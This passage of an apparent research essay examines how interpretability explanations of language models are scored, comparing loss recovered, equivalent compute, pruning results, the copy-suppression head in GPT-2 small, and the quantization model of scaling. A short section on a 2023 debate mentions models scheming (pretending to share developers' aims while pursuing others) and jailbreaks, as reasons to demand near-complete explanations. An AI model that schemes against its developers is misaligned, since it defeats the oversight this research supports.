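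Karvonen concludes that the methods remove the same "easily correctable" error. A rank-2 change is too small to hold much missing computation, so his result is good evidence that part of the gap is a simple mismatch. But at least half of the gap remained after fine-tuning, and the lower loss was not reliably accompanied by better explanations. Fine-tuned SAEs improved on some tests of whether their directions match recognisable concepts and got worse on others. SAEs trained to preserve predictions from the start reached a similar loss but did notably worse on several of these tests.

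Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tried the other idea from the dialogue, a linear function on top of the explanation. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, typically 32 to 128 per token, and set the rest to zero. Without further training, this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstructed MLP output was less accurate than using the average output for every token. They think the likely cause is an extra normalization layer after each MLP, which would be a case of the problem Nanda described.

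They then trained a linear map on the output of the remaining neurons. The divergence from the original model's predictions fell below that of transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output much more accurately. The repair therefore made the same neurons look like a good explanation instead of a poor one. Some of the advantage over transcoders may come from the extra training, which used the model's predictions as a target. The repair is also large, with about 6.6 million trainable parameters per layer.

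Pruning research shows that training can compensate for missing parts of a model. Pruning permanently removes weights from a model so that it needs fewer resources to run. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares several methods on OPT-125M, a small language model. With 70% of the weights removed, SparseGPT, an established method, raised the loss by 2.14 nats, while a method that also adapts a limited set of weights raised it by 0.44. *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (2026) reports that a model pruned in small steps, with training between them, performed comparably to the original. The training data included worked examples of reasoning, so some of the final model's ability was probably new. A substituted model that recovers after fine-tuning may likewise have lost important computation and replaced it.

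Two controls would make fine-tuning results easier to interpret. The first is to rotate all the activations by a fixed amount, which loses no information but disrupts every later layer, and check that fine-tuning repairs nearly all the damage. The second is to delete a known set of dictionary directions and measure how much of that damage the same fine-tuning repairs. If it repaired little, the 30% to 55% that Chen and colleagues recovered would probably be mismatch. If it repaired half, their result would be weak evidence about the cause.

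### Different tests of one decomposition

The shortfall also depends on the test. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition scores from 8% to 82% across tests, although its pieces stay the same, so none of these scores is simply the share of the computation that the decomposition captures.

Some of the spread reflects real errors, because switching off components that are truly unnecessary should not hurt performance. Cancellation makes other cases harder to judge. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two components that push the output in opposite directions, so removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone does harm. Both would count as unnecessary in a test that always removes them together, but as necessary in one that tries every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the stricter test, but they do not think a good decomposition has to survive every combination a search can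 find.

They also found that transcoders trained to preserve the model's output did worse when the test differed from the training conditions, whereas the weight decomposition was more robust. A high score on one test may therefore show only that the method learned to do well on that test.

### Whether a damaged model resembles a smaller one

A substituted model may not have the abilities a reader would expect from an ordinary model with the same loss. Loss predicts ability fairly well among intact models, but pruned models show that it can predict ability poorly after damage.

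*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Wanda, an existing pruning method, with CAP, a new one that uses reasoning examples to decide which weights to keep. Both remove 20% of the weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests are ARC-Challenge (school science questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and GSM8K (maths word problems). The losses below are the natural logarithms of the reported perplexities.

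| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.83 | 81.1% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Pruned with Wanda | 2.16 | 43.9% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Pruned with CAP | 2.26 | 70.8% | 63.1% | 65.4% |

The Wanda version would rank higher on the compute scale because its loss is 0.1 nats lower. But the CAP version scored 27 percentage points higher on the science questions, and 7 points lower on the maths problems. Each test used samples of 128 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap on the science questions is too large for that. It shows that two damaged versions of one model can have very different abilities from those their losses suggest.

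Damage can also affect some abilities much more than others. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning performance declines gently as pruning increases, while factual question answering collapses in almost every model once pruning removes more than 40% to 50% of the weights. Language modelling lies between the two. The study suggests that models have less redundancy for recalling facts than for reasoning. If so, the average loss would understate how much factual knowledge a heavily pruned model has lost.

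Pruned reasoning models sometimes never finish the chain of reasoning they write before answering, which may be another sign of damage. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines MATH-500 problems that the intact version of one such model had solved. With half its weights removed, the model still solved 68% of them, answered 13% incorrectly, and never finished reasoning on the other 19%. With 70% removed, models of this family fell into repetitive loops three to six times as often as the intact ones. Small intact models can loop too, so attributing the loops to damage would require showing that pruned models loop more often than intact models with the same loss.

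None of these three studies makes that comparison, and no published work appears to make it for a model with an SAE inserted. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Anders and Bloom ran standard benchmarks on such a model in 2024. Chen and colleagues also tested theirs on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but they did not include a smaller model with the same loss.

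### An experiment with matched losses

The Pythia family would suit such an experiment. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025), a study of how pruning affects memorized text, already provides one matched pair. The intact 12-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.00 nats. At the lighter setting, four of the five ways of pruning it raised the loss to between 2.08 and 2.12, close to the intact 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.11.

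A full experiment would adjust five models until they had the same loss on the same text:

- the 12-billion-parameter model with an SAE inserted
- a smaller intact model
- an earlier checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model
- a pruned version of it
- a version with random errors of the kind Lee and Heimersheim used

The intact models come only in certain sizes, so the researchers would choose the smaller model first and adjust the others to match it. They would then test all five on factual questions, multi-step reasoning and copying from earlier text. Copying needs its own test because Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated training data harmed it far more than the average loss suggested. The researchers would need about 1,600 questions per test to tell a 5-point difference in accuracy from chance, or fewer if they compared the models' answers question by question.

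The loss on individual tokens would help identify the cause. Nanda recalled in the dialogue that larger models seem to differ from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, rather than by predicting every token slightly better. An SAE that left out the computation behind those gains would raise the loss mostly on those tokens, and the substituted model would resemble the smaller model or the earlier checkpoint. General damage would raise the loss on many tokens, including easy ones that the smaller model predicts well, and the substituted model would more closely resemble the version with random errors. Repeating the comparison after brief fine-tuning would show which of these losses a small correction can repair.

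## Scoring a circuit that covers one component or one task

Equivalent compute suits an explanation of a whole model, but most circuit hypotheses cover much less, such as a single attention head or the parts of a model that handle one kind of sentence. A single head barely affects the total loss, so almost any explanation of it scores well on the compute scale. When a circuit handles one kind of sentence, researchers usually measure something other than the loss, and no general scaling curve converts that measurement into compute.

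### One attention head on the compute scale

The 344-million-parameter model in the study by Chudnovsky and colleagues has a loss 0.564 nats above the floor, on a curve with an exponent of 0.317. Suppose that removing one of its attention heads raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and that substituting an explanation of the head restores half of this. The compute formula gives these values:

- **Head removed:** (1 + 0.01 / 0.564)^(−1/0.317) = 94.6%
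- **Head replaced by its explanation:** (1 + 0.005 / 0.564)^(−1/0.317) = 97.3%

The model scores 95% equivalent compute with the head removed and nothing explained, so a score of 97% does not mean the explanation is nearly complete. The small damage assumed here is not unusual. In one case, zeroing a whole attention layer in Gemma-7B raised the loss by only 0.014 nats.

Good scores for single heads don't guarantee a good score for the whole model. If the loss increases from each head added up, replacing 100 such heads together would raise the loss by 0.5 nats and reduce the equivalent compute to 14%. A decomposition of the whole model avoids this problem because all of its errors affect the loss at once.

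### Rescaling between the ablated and the original model

One remedy is the "compute efficiency recovered" that Conmy suggested. He gave no formula, but the obvious one has the same form as percent recovered, with equivalent compute in place of loss:

compute recovered = (C_sub − C_base) / (1 − C_base)

C_sub is the equivalent compute of the substituted model, and C_base is that of the ablated model. For the half-explained head, this gives (0.973 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946), or 49% using unrounded inputs. Percent recovered is 50%.

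The two scores nearly agree because the scaling curve is almost straight over such a small change in loss. Converting to compute multiplies both changes in loss by nearly the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The curve's floor and exponent therefore barely affect the score, and three loss measurements give nearly the same number without fitting a curve.

An expansion of the compute formula shows when the scores start to differ. If r is the fraction of the loss recovered and D is the damage from ablation, the rescaled score is lower than r by approximately

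r · (1 − r) · (1 + 1/γ) / 2 · D / (L_orig − E)

For the half-explained head, this is 0.25 × 2.08 × 0.018, or about 0.01. The difference grows in proportion to the last factor, the damage from ablation relative to the model's distance from the floor. The table keeps the explanation at 50% of the loss recovered and increases the damage, using the exact formula:

| Loss added by removal (nats) | Equivalent compute, part removed | Equivalent compute, part half explained | Rescaled score |
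|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 97% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| 1 | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The last row corresponds roughly to a baseline of uniform guessing. Rescaling hardly matters there because the ablated model has almost no equivalent compute to subtract. The compute scale therefore adds information only when the damage from ablation is large compared with the distance to the floor, which is usually the case for a whole model or its residual stream but rarely for one head.

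A large model reaches this point sooner because its loss is closer to the floor. If removing a part from a model trained with 10^24 operations raised the loss by 0.01 nats, the refitted Chinchilla curve would give an equivalent compute of 68%, and a half-complete explanation would have a rescaled score of 44%. But one head is a smaller part of a larger model, so removing it may raise the loss by much less than 0.01 nats.

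For large damage, the result also depends on how the researcher rescales. Using the logarithm of compute, which counts each tenfold reduction equally, would give 38% instead of 10% in the third row. It would give 50% in the first row, so the choice makes no practical difference for a single head.

### The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict a second "love", which becomes the model's prediction if the head is removed.

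To find out how much of the head's work this rule covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does:

1. They deleted the information the head moves from each earlier token, unless the model was already predicting that token when the head began its work.
2. From the remaining information, they kept only the part that directly lowers the probability of the token the head is attending to.

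They then compared the model's predictions with its predictions when the head was mean-ablated. The rule accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

In the 2023 dialogue, Neel Nanda, who had mentored the project, described this figure as a fraction of loss recovered, but the main measure was KL divergence. The score is one minus the ratio of the divergence under the rule to the divergence under mean ablation. KL divergence mostly reflects tokens that already have a high probability. McDougall and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss changes in loss from unlikely tokens, so they also checked the loss recovered. A KL divergence also can't be placed on a scaling curve for loss, because it would equal the rise in loss only if the original model's predictions matched the true frequencies of the next token.

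The rule restricts which tokens the head may act on and what it may do to them. It does not predict how strongly the head attends to each remaining token. That still depends on the model's own query, so a stricter explanation has to cover the query too. McDougall and colleagues assumed that the head identifies a predicted token by its unembedding, the direction the model uses at the end to calculate that token's score. When they reduced the query to these directions, performance fell sharply. Nanda put the result at 30% to 40% in the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues.

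There is good evidence that the head suppresses tokens the model is predicting, but much weaker evidence about how it identifies them. McDougall and colleagues say the project's main limitation is their poor understanding of the query. As in the causal-scrubbing experiments, the explanation that left more of the computation to the model scored higher.

This difference would be barely visible on the compute scale. Suppose that removing the head raised the loss by 0.01 nats in the 344-million-parameter example, and that the two explanations recovered 77% and 35% of that increase. Their equivalent compute would be 98.7% and 96.4%. Rescaling would give 76% and 34%, which restores the difference but adds no information to the original percentages.

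A participant from Redwood replied to Nanda that 30% to 40% was not a complete explanation and the standard might have to be closer to "many nines of reliability". As other evidence, Nanda said he believed the researchers had sampled from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, set aside those the rule already covered, and found that the rest were mostly variants of copy suppression. In some of these variants, the tokenizer had split a word differently because no space came before it.

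If he remembered correctly, the missing 23% may be mostly exceptions to the rule rather than a second, unknown function. But McDougall and colleagues had also refined their test by looking for apparent copy suppression that it missed, then adjusting it to include those cases. This improves the description of a known function but could easily overlook a different one.

Copy suppression also complicates the baseline for other heads. If a researcher removes a head that copies a name, the suppression head has less to suppress, so the model's performance drops by less than the copying head contributed. McDougall and colleagues found that this explains only part of how GPT-2 small compensates for missing heads. Percent recovered and the rescaled compute score both divide by the damage from removal, so this underestimate affects both.

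### Task scores without a scaling curve

For a circuit that performs one task, researchers measure the behaviour directly on a chosen set of prompts. A standard prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

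The logit difference can stay the same while the loss changes greatly. If "Mary" is 20 times as probable as "John", the logit difference is 3.0, whether the probabilities are 80% and 4% or 2% and 0.1%. The loss on "Mary" is 0.22 nats in the first case and 3.91 in the second. Accuracy is even less informative, since it measures only whether the model prefers the right answer.

Unlike the average loss, a task score depends on a particular set of prompts, and as training continues it may stay flat, rise quickly and then level off. Some narrow test scores can still be converted into lost model size or training compute. Hernandez and colleagues could express damage to copying as a smaller model size because they had measured the same test across a family of models. Each task needs its own measurements across models, and its score has to keep improving with size or compute.

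Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report such measurements for four simple tasks in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, measuring behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and finding circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion. They used the logit difference for two tasks, which were choosing the name in sentences like the one about John and Mary and choosing a pronoun to match a name. They used a difference in probability for the other two, which were completing a year and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the score was the total probability of endings above 32 minus the total probability of the other endings.

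For each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's score. They tested a circuit by resample ablation, replacing the value of every connection outside it with the value from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and John should receive it. The 80% threshold is therefore much like percent recovered.

### Matching a checkpoint or a smaller model by task score

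With these data, a researcher could look for the checkpoint whose task score equals the circuit's and report the share of training compute used up to that point. The result would depend mostly on when the ability appeared. Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the John and Mary task, emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, or 0.7% to 2.7% of training. The models' ability to do the task appeared at the same time or just afterwards.

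If most of the improvement happened in that interval, a circuit that kept 20% of the final score would match a checkpoint at around 1% of training, and one that kept 80% would match a checkpoint at perhaps 2%. A circuit that kept the whole score could match almost any later checkpoint, so near the top of the scale, a small error in the task score could move the result from 3% of training to 100%. The timing of such jumps can also vary with the random seed, so the same circuit might get a different compute score if the developer repeated the training with another seed.

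Smaller models are no better as a reference for these tasks, because every model except the smallest, with 70 million parameters, ended training with about the same task scores. A 2.8-billion-parameter model with no part replaced would match one with 160 million parameters and so have an equivalent size of 6%. Larger models also did not always learn faster. On the John and Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model and more slowly than those in between.

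Some circuits may have no match. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression heads lower the score on this task by reducing the probability of the correct name, so a circuit without them can score higher than the whole model. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia these heads instead help by suppressing the wrong name.

We can also tell little about how two models do a task from the fact that their scores are equal. In this study, the evidence for a shared mechanism came from examining the circuits. The overall algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size, even when different heads took over parts of it, though larger models used larger circuits. This similarity is a reason to expect explanations of small models to help with larger ones, at least on tasks this simple, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a task score into an amount of compute.

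The choice of prompts can also make a general mechanism look specialised. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression accounts for "anti-induction" heads, which other researchers had identified by their response to repeated sequences. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), Campregher and colleagues studied heads that favour a fact the model has learned over a false statement in the prompt. They found that these heads suppress copying in general, and that strengthening them could suppress correct facts too. A circuit can score well on one set of prompts even if its description is wrong about what its parts do on other prompts.

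### Testing a claim on a weakened copy of the model

Dmitry Vaintrob proposed another way to treat local explanations in January 2025. In *Dmitry's Koan*, he argues that nobody can interpret a network outright, only at a given level of precision. At the coarse extreme, short sequences of three or four tokens account for most of the improvement over an untrained model. At the other extreme, an explanation would have to include every accident of training, down to memorized lines of fan fiction that a few dozen web pages happen to quote. Vaintrob wants researchers to choose a level in between and state it as a loss:

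1. Make a series of weakened versions of the model and measure the loss of each.
2. Find the version whose loss equals the chosen level.
3. Run the interpretability experiment on that version.

The weakened versions could be training checkpoints, but Vaintrob prefers copies whose weights lie close to the trained ones. The procedure starts from the trained weights and alternates between small training steps, which lower the loss, and random noise added to the weights, which raises it. The loss settles somewhat above its original value, and more noise gives a weaker copy. The method is a form of Langevin sampling, and researchers often add a pull towards the original weights to stop the copy from drifting away.

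Noise should destroy some abilities before others. A behaviour that depends on the precise values of many weights is easy to disrupt, and the training steps will restore it only if it lowers the loss enough. Vaintrob expects memorized passages to disappear first, because each takes a lot of information to store and barely affects the average loss. Widely useful circuits should last longer.

The copy keeps the original's structure, which matters for a claim about one component. A smaller model has no counterpart to head 7 in layer 10. A checkpoint has a head in the same position, but Tigges and colleagues' results show that it may have had a different role earlier in training. A checkpoint also lacks whatever the model learned last. Vaintrob considers this a drawback because models often learn narrow rules before more general ones, and he wants the weakened model to keep the general ones.

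*Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, a follow-up published the next day, explains what the copies are for. Interventions on a network nearly always make it perform worse, so a researcher may not know whether they have isolated a real circuit or combined pieces of several others into something that looks like one. Ideally, the same intervention would do no further harm to a sufficiently weakened copy, and the effect under study would remain. This would suggest that the circuit is real and that the damage to the original network came from the circuit's entanglement with finer details.

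The copy-suppression head would be a natural test case. A researcher could raise GPT-2 small's loss by, say, 0.05 nats and measure again how much of the head's effect the copy-suppression rule covers, which was originally 77%. If the rule then covered nearly all of the remaining effect, the missing part was probably fine detail. If the figure stayed at 77%, the explanation would be missing something about as robust as copy suppression itself. The researcher would also have to check that the head still had a substantial effect, since explaining all of a negligible effect would mean little. The result would be a percentage with a stated precision, and the extra 0.05 nats could be expressed as equivalent compute.

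In the comments, one reader asked why anyone should study the intermediate model when the aim is to explain the original. The reader noted that a given loss can be reached in many ways, such as moving the weights in a straight line until the loss is high enough. The reader also doubted that the sampled copy would be "maximally general", as Vaintrob had put it, because it is unclear whether a model that combines very general circuits with pure memorization is more general overall than one with only moderately general circuits. Vaintrob answered that the purpose is to remove confounding behaviours, and that a researcher should weaken the model as far as possible without losing the effect.

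Another reader pointed out that some abilities may appear only above a critical model size. The share of the loss that an explanation covers could then peak near that size instead of changing smoothly, which would make a loss level a less natural measure of understanding. Vaintrob agreed that noise would only partly switch off many behaviours. In physics, heating can isolate one force because different forces often operate at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, but he doubted that the circuits in a language model separate so cleanly. Two copies with the same loss might also have different circuits switched off, so an experiment would need several samples.

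For the choice of loss, Vaintrob first suggested the gap between the model and a much stronger one, reasoning that smaller improvements are probably minor. In the comments he called such levels much too fine for most current experiments. He also warned that fine-tuning changes the loss unpredictably, and that some models could lower their loss simply by making all their predictions more confident.

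Neither post reports a trial of the method on a circuit. Vaintrob suggests starting with an existing experiment that copies activations from one passage into another. Replacing activations in late layers changes how the model continues the text, but the model corrects for replacements in early layers. He would repeat this on weakened copies of the model and look for a level of weakening at which the late-layer replacement does no additional damage. Researchers already use the sampling step to estimate how many parameters a network effectively uses. Vaintrob estimates that it takes more compute than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it. That is feasible for GPT-2 small, but most people studying a frontier model don't have that much compute.

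## Whether ninety percent recovered means most of the computation is understood

Given how researchers calculate these scores, recovering 90% of the loss does not imply that 90% of the model is understood, and an equivalent compute of 10% does not imply that 10% is understood. In 2023, several safety researchers debated whether an explanation could score 90% and still leave out everything that matters for safety. Researchers can also use a theory of how models acquire skills to test whether equivalent compute measures how much of a model is understood.

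### The case for a standard of 98% or higher

The debate took place in the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. Neel Nanda doubted that an explanation has to cover anything like 99% of a model's performance. Ryan Greenblatt replied with an argument in three steps:

1. An explanation that recovers less than about 98% of GPT-4's loss, measured from unigram or bigram frequencies, brings the model down to the level of GPT-3.5.
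2. What matters for safety is what the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't.
3. An explanation that recovers 90% may therefore cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

Greenblatt had not checked the 98% in step 1, but the losses measured on the Pile allow a rough test. If GPT-4's loss there were 0.6 bits per byte, the illustrative value used earlier, the largest GPT-3 model would recover 92% of GPT-4's improvement over a bigram baseline and 95% of its improvement over a unigram baseline. GPT-3.5 was stronger than GPT-3, so 98% is plausible for it. On the same assumption, a substitute that recovered 90% of the improvement over the bigram baseline would predict slightly worse than GPT-3. These comparisons are sensitive to the assumed loss, and at 0.5 bits per byte GPT-3 would recover only 86% of the improvement over the bigram baseline.

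Buck Shlegeris also relied on step 2. He argued that ambitious uses of interpretability have to deal with properties of future models that current models lack, and he asked for "many nines of reliability". Greenblatt thought that roughly 99% was right for large models.

Step 2 suits some purposes better than others. Greenblatt was thinking mainly of ambitious ones, such as checking a model for scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones). Nanda also wanted to explain why models refuse requests and why jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) succeed. Weaker models also refuse requests and can be jailbroken, and Greenblatt suggested studying refusals in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

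Step 3 is only that the explanation may miss what matters. Greenblatt acknowledged that an explanation at 90% could include much that is specific to GPT-4, and that it's impossible to tell from the score whether it does. His argument is therefore a reason to distrust the score, but not evidence that any particular explanation leaves out the dangerous abilities.

### Whether the difference lies in a few places

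Nanda called the 98% figure a compelling point, but replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that GPT-4 is not simply 1% better everywhere. He speculated that most of the overall difference between the two models also comes from such places, and cited a study of smaller models.

That study only partly supports Nanda. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Larger models did predict a growing share of tokens almost perfectly, as he remembered. But on most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes rather than in a single jump, and most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats each.

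If Nanda is right about the crucial places, the average loss is an even poorer guide to whether an explanation gets them right. An explanation could score 99% and miss them all, while one that describes them correctly could score 90% because it is slightly wrong about common words. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews research with a similar finding, that splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples reveals sudden improvements that don't show in the average.

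Shlegeris proposed a more direct test. Researchers would derive an explanation from a large model, add it to a small one, and see whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where the large model is far better. If it did, the explanation must contain something the small model lacked. Nanda suggested a related test on hard multiple-choice questions, which would look for a small part of the large model that preserves 80% of its advantage. Both Redwood researchers expected this to fail, but Shlegeris encouraged Nanda to try, because success would support one of his main reasons for optimism.

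Greenblatt gave a similar example with programming problems. Suppose GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would clearly cover something GPT-3.5 lacks, even though it preserved only 80% of GPT-4's score. He expected reaching that score to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because one wrong token can break a program, which makes task scores more sensitive to errors.

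In the comments, Arthur Conmy suggested that the abilities relevant to safety may appear suddenly from one generation to the next. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted could then have a higher loss than GPT-3.5 and still do things GPT-3.5 can't. Greenblatt doubted that this would matter much. The pruning results make Conmy's scenario credible, since one pruned model did far better on science questions than another with a lower loss, but nobody seems to have tested it on a model with an SAE inserted.

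### The quantization model of scaling

Getting from "10% of the compute" to "10% understood" requires a rule that connects a model's loss to how much it has learned. Michaud and colleagues propose one, which they call the quantization model. (Storing weights at low precision is also called quantization, but is unrelated.) They suppose that a network learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as a fact or a way to continue a numbered list, and that it either has each one or lacks it. In their model, some skills help with many more tokens than others, and the network learns the most used ones first.

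Number the skills from the most used to the least used, and suppose that each token depends on just one of them. The share of tokens that need skill k is

p(k) = k^(−(1 + a)) / Z

The exponent a is positive and sets how quickly use falls off down the list. Z is the sum of k^(−(1 + a)) over all skills, which makes the shares add up to one. If lacking a skill adds b nats to the loss on each token that needs it, a model with the first n skills has a loss above the floor of

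L(n) − E = b · (p(n + 1) + p(n + 2) + …)

When n is large, an integral is a good approximation to this sum:

L(n) − E ≈ (b / Z) · ∫ k^(−(1 + a)) dk, from n to infinity = b / (a · Z) · n^(−a)

The loss above the floor therefore falls as n^(−a). With a = 0.3, ten times as many skills halve the distance to the floor. The curve looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

### From a share of compute to a share of skills

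The number of skills a network can learn depends on what limits it. If the limit is its size and every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. The loss above the floor then falls as N^(−a), and the share of skills that a substituted model keeps is

share of skills = ((L_orig − E) / (L_sub − E))^(1/a)

This is the formula for compute-optimal size, with a in place of α, so the share of skills equals the equivalent size and is larger than the equivalent compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10% of the compute trains a model with 32% of the parameters, which would have 32% of the skills. Dividing compute between size and data in the way the theory predicts is best gives 37% for a = 0.3. If inserting OpenAI's SAE made GPT-4 lose skills in the order that shrinking it would, the result of 10% of the compute would mean that GPT-4 kept about a third of its skills.

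The conversion is different when researchers read equivalent compute off a training curve, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. The model's size is then fixed, and the number of training steps sets the limit. Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill takes longer to learn the less often it is used, in proportion to 1/p(k). Reaching skill n then takes a number of steps proportional to n^(1 + a), so the number of skills grows as the steps to the power 1/(1 + a). With a = 0.3, the two methods give these shares:

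| Equivalent compute | Share of skills, scaling curve | Share of skills, training curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 59% |
| 27% | 52% | 37% |
| 10% | 32% | 17% |
| 1% | 10% | 3% |

The last column is somewhat uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model in which the two exponents are equal, which seems to fit published results better. Equal exponents would make the number of skills proportional to the number of steps. This is the only case in which a substituted model that matched the original at 10% of its training compute would have 10% of the original's skills.

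### Which skills an explanation misses

These conversions all assume that the explanation misses the least-used skills first, as a smaller or less trained model does. A substitution could just as well damage a common skill, which would affect the loss very differently.

With a = 0.3, about 25% of tokens need the most used skill. Lacking only that skill raises the loss by b / Z, and lacking every skill beyond the nth raises it by b / (a · Z) · n^(−a). The two increases are equal when n^(−a) = a, which gives n = (1/a)^(1/a), so lacking the most used skill raises the loss as much as lacking every skill beyond about the 55th.

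The point at which the costs are equal depends heavily on the exponent a. If a is 0.348, the size exponent in the refitted Chinchilla curve, it is about the 21st skill. If a is 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, apparently without allowing for a loss floor, it would be about the ten-trillionth.

For example, suppose a model has learned 10,000 skills, a is 0.3, and lacking a skill adds 2 nats to the loss on the tokens that need it. The model's loss is then 0.11 nats above the floor. The table shows the scores when a substitution removes different sets of skills, with a model that has no skills as the baseline for loss recovered.

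| Skills the substitution removes | Skills left | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% (on average) | 99% | 0.02 | 99% | 58% |
| A random 10% (on average) | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 3% |
| All but the 335 most used | 3% | 0.19 | 90% | 3% |
| The 9,000 least used | 10% | 0.11 | 94% | 10% |
| The most used one | 99.99% | 0.51 | 73% | 0.3% |

A score of 90% recovered can therefore mean that the model kept 9,000 of its 10,000 skills or only 335. The percentage recovered matches the share of skills kept if the substitution removes common and rare skills alike, while the equivalent size matches that share if the rarest skills are lost first. No score calculated from the total loss can distinguish these cases.

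Under these assumptions, the equivalent size does give a lower limit on the share of skills that survives. Removing the rarest skills raises the loss least for a given number removed, so any other pattern of damage leaves more skills for the same rise in loss. If the substitution also raises the loss by pushing activations into unusual states, the true share is higher still.

Nobody seems to have measured whether SAEs mainly lose rare skills or also degrade common ones. Training minimises an SAE's average error, so a direction that matters on one token in a million has little influence on the dictionary. This is a reason to expect the rarest skills to be lost first. But an SAE also makes small errors on nearly every token, which can affect common skills as well. A researcher could test this by grouping tokens by how often similar ones occur in the training data, measuring the rise in loss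 for each group, and comparing the results with those of a smaller model that has the same total loss.

Counting skills doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry either. In the example, removing the 9,000 least used skills hurts performance about a fifth as much as removing the most used one. If the abilities that matter for safety are rare in web text, an explanation could miss them and still score high on any of these scales.

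### Evidence for and against separate skills

The clearest support for the quantization model comes from artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The task frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4, so some tasks appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a smooth scaling curve when the data have the right structure, but here the researchers had built that structure in.

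"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for the same structure in language, using 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million non-embedding parameters already predicted well. It grouped the tokens by the similarity of their gradients, which show how training on each token would change the model's weights. Many groups shared a pattern, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the scaling of Pythia's loss implied 1.08. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it is compatible with 1.08 but also with many other values. An exponent of 1.24 would make a equal to 0.24, close to the 0.3 used above.

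Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate units. Predictions for most tokens improve gradually as models grow, and they concede that a smooth process might explain this more simply than many overlapping skills. They also treat skills as independent, although some probably build on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) repeats this objection and adds that the units researchers find in practice often don't correspond to interpretable skills. If so, even an accurate count of the units would be a poor measure of how much a person could understand.

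Researchers still use and modify the theory. The version in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets skills take up different numbers of parameters and adds skills in order of frequency until the parameters run out. If rare skills take up more parameters than common ones, a model with a third of another model's parameters has more than a third of its skills.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the theory on models that read the same data repeatedly. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Having less data hurt the larger models more. The Chinchilla formula can't reproduce this because its size and data terms are separate. A formula inspired by the skill-learning view, with a gradual transition between size and data limits, fitted better than both Chinchilla's and the plain skill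 model. The theory was a useful starting point, but the two columns of skill shares assume a sharp division between these limits, which is too simple.

Scaling curves can also arise without separate skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss falls with more training data from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much each extra token of context reduces uncertainty about the next. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched experiments on two bodies of text. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a model contains countable skills, and "a third of the skills" may not describe anything real inside it.

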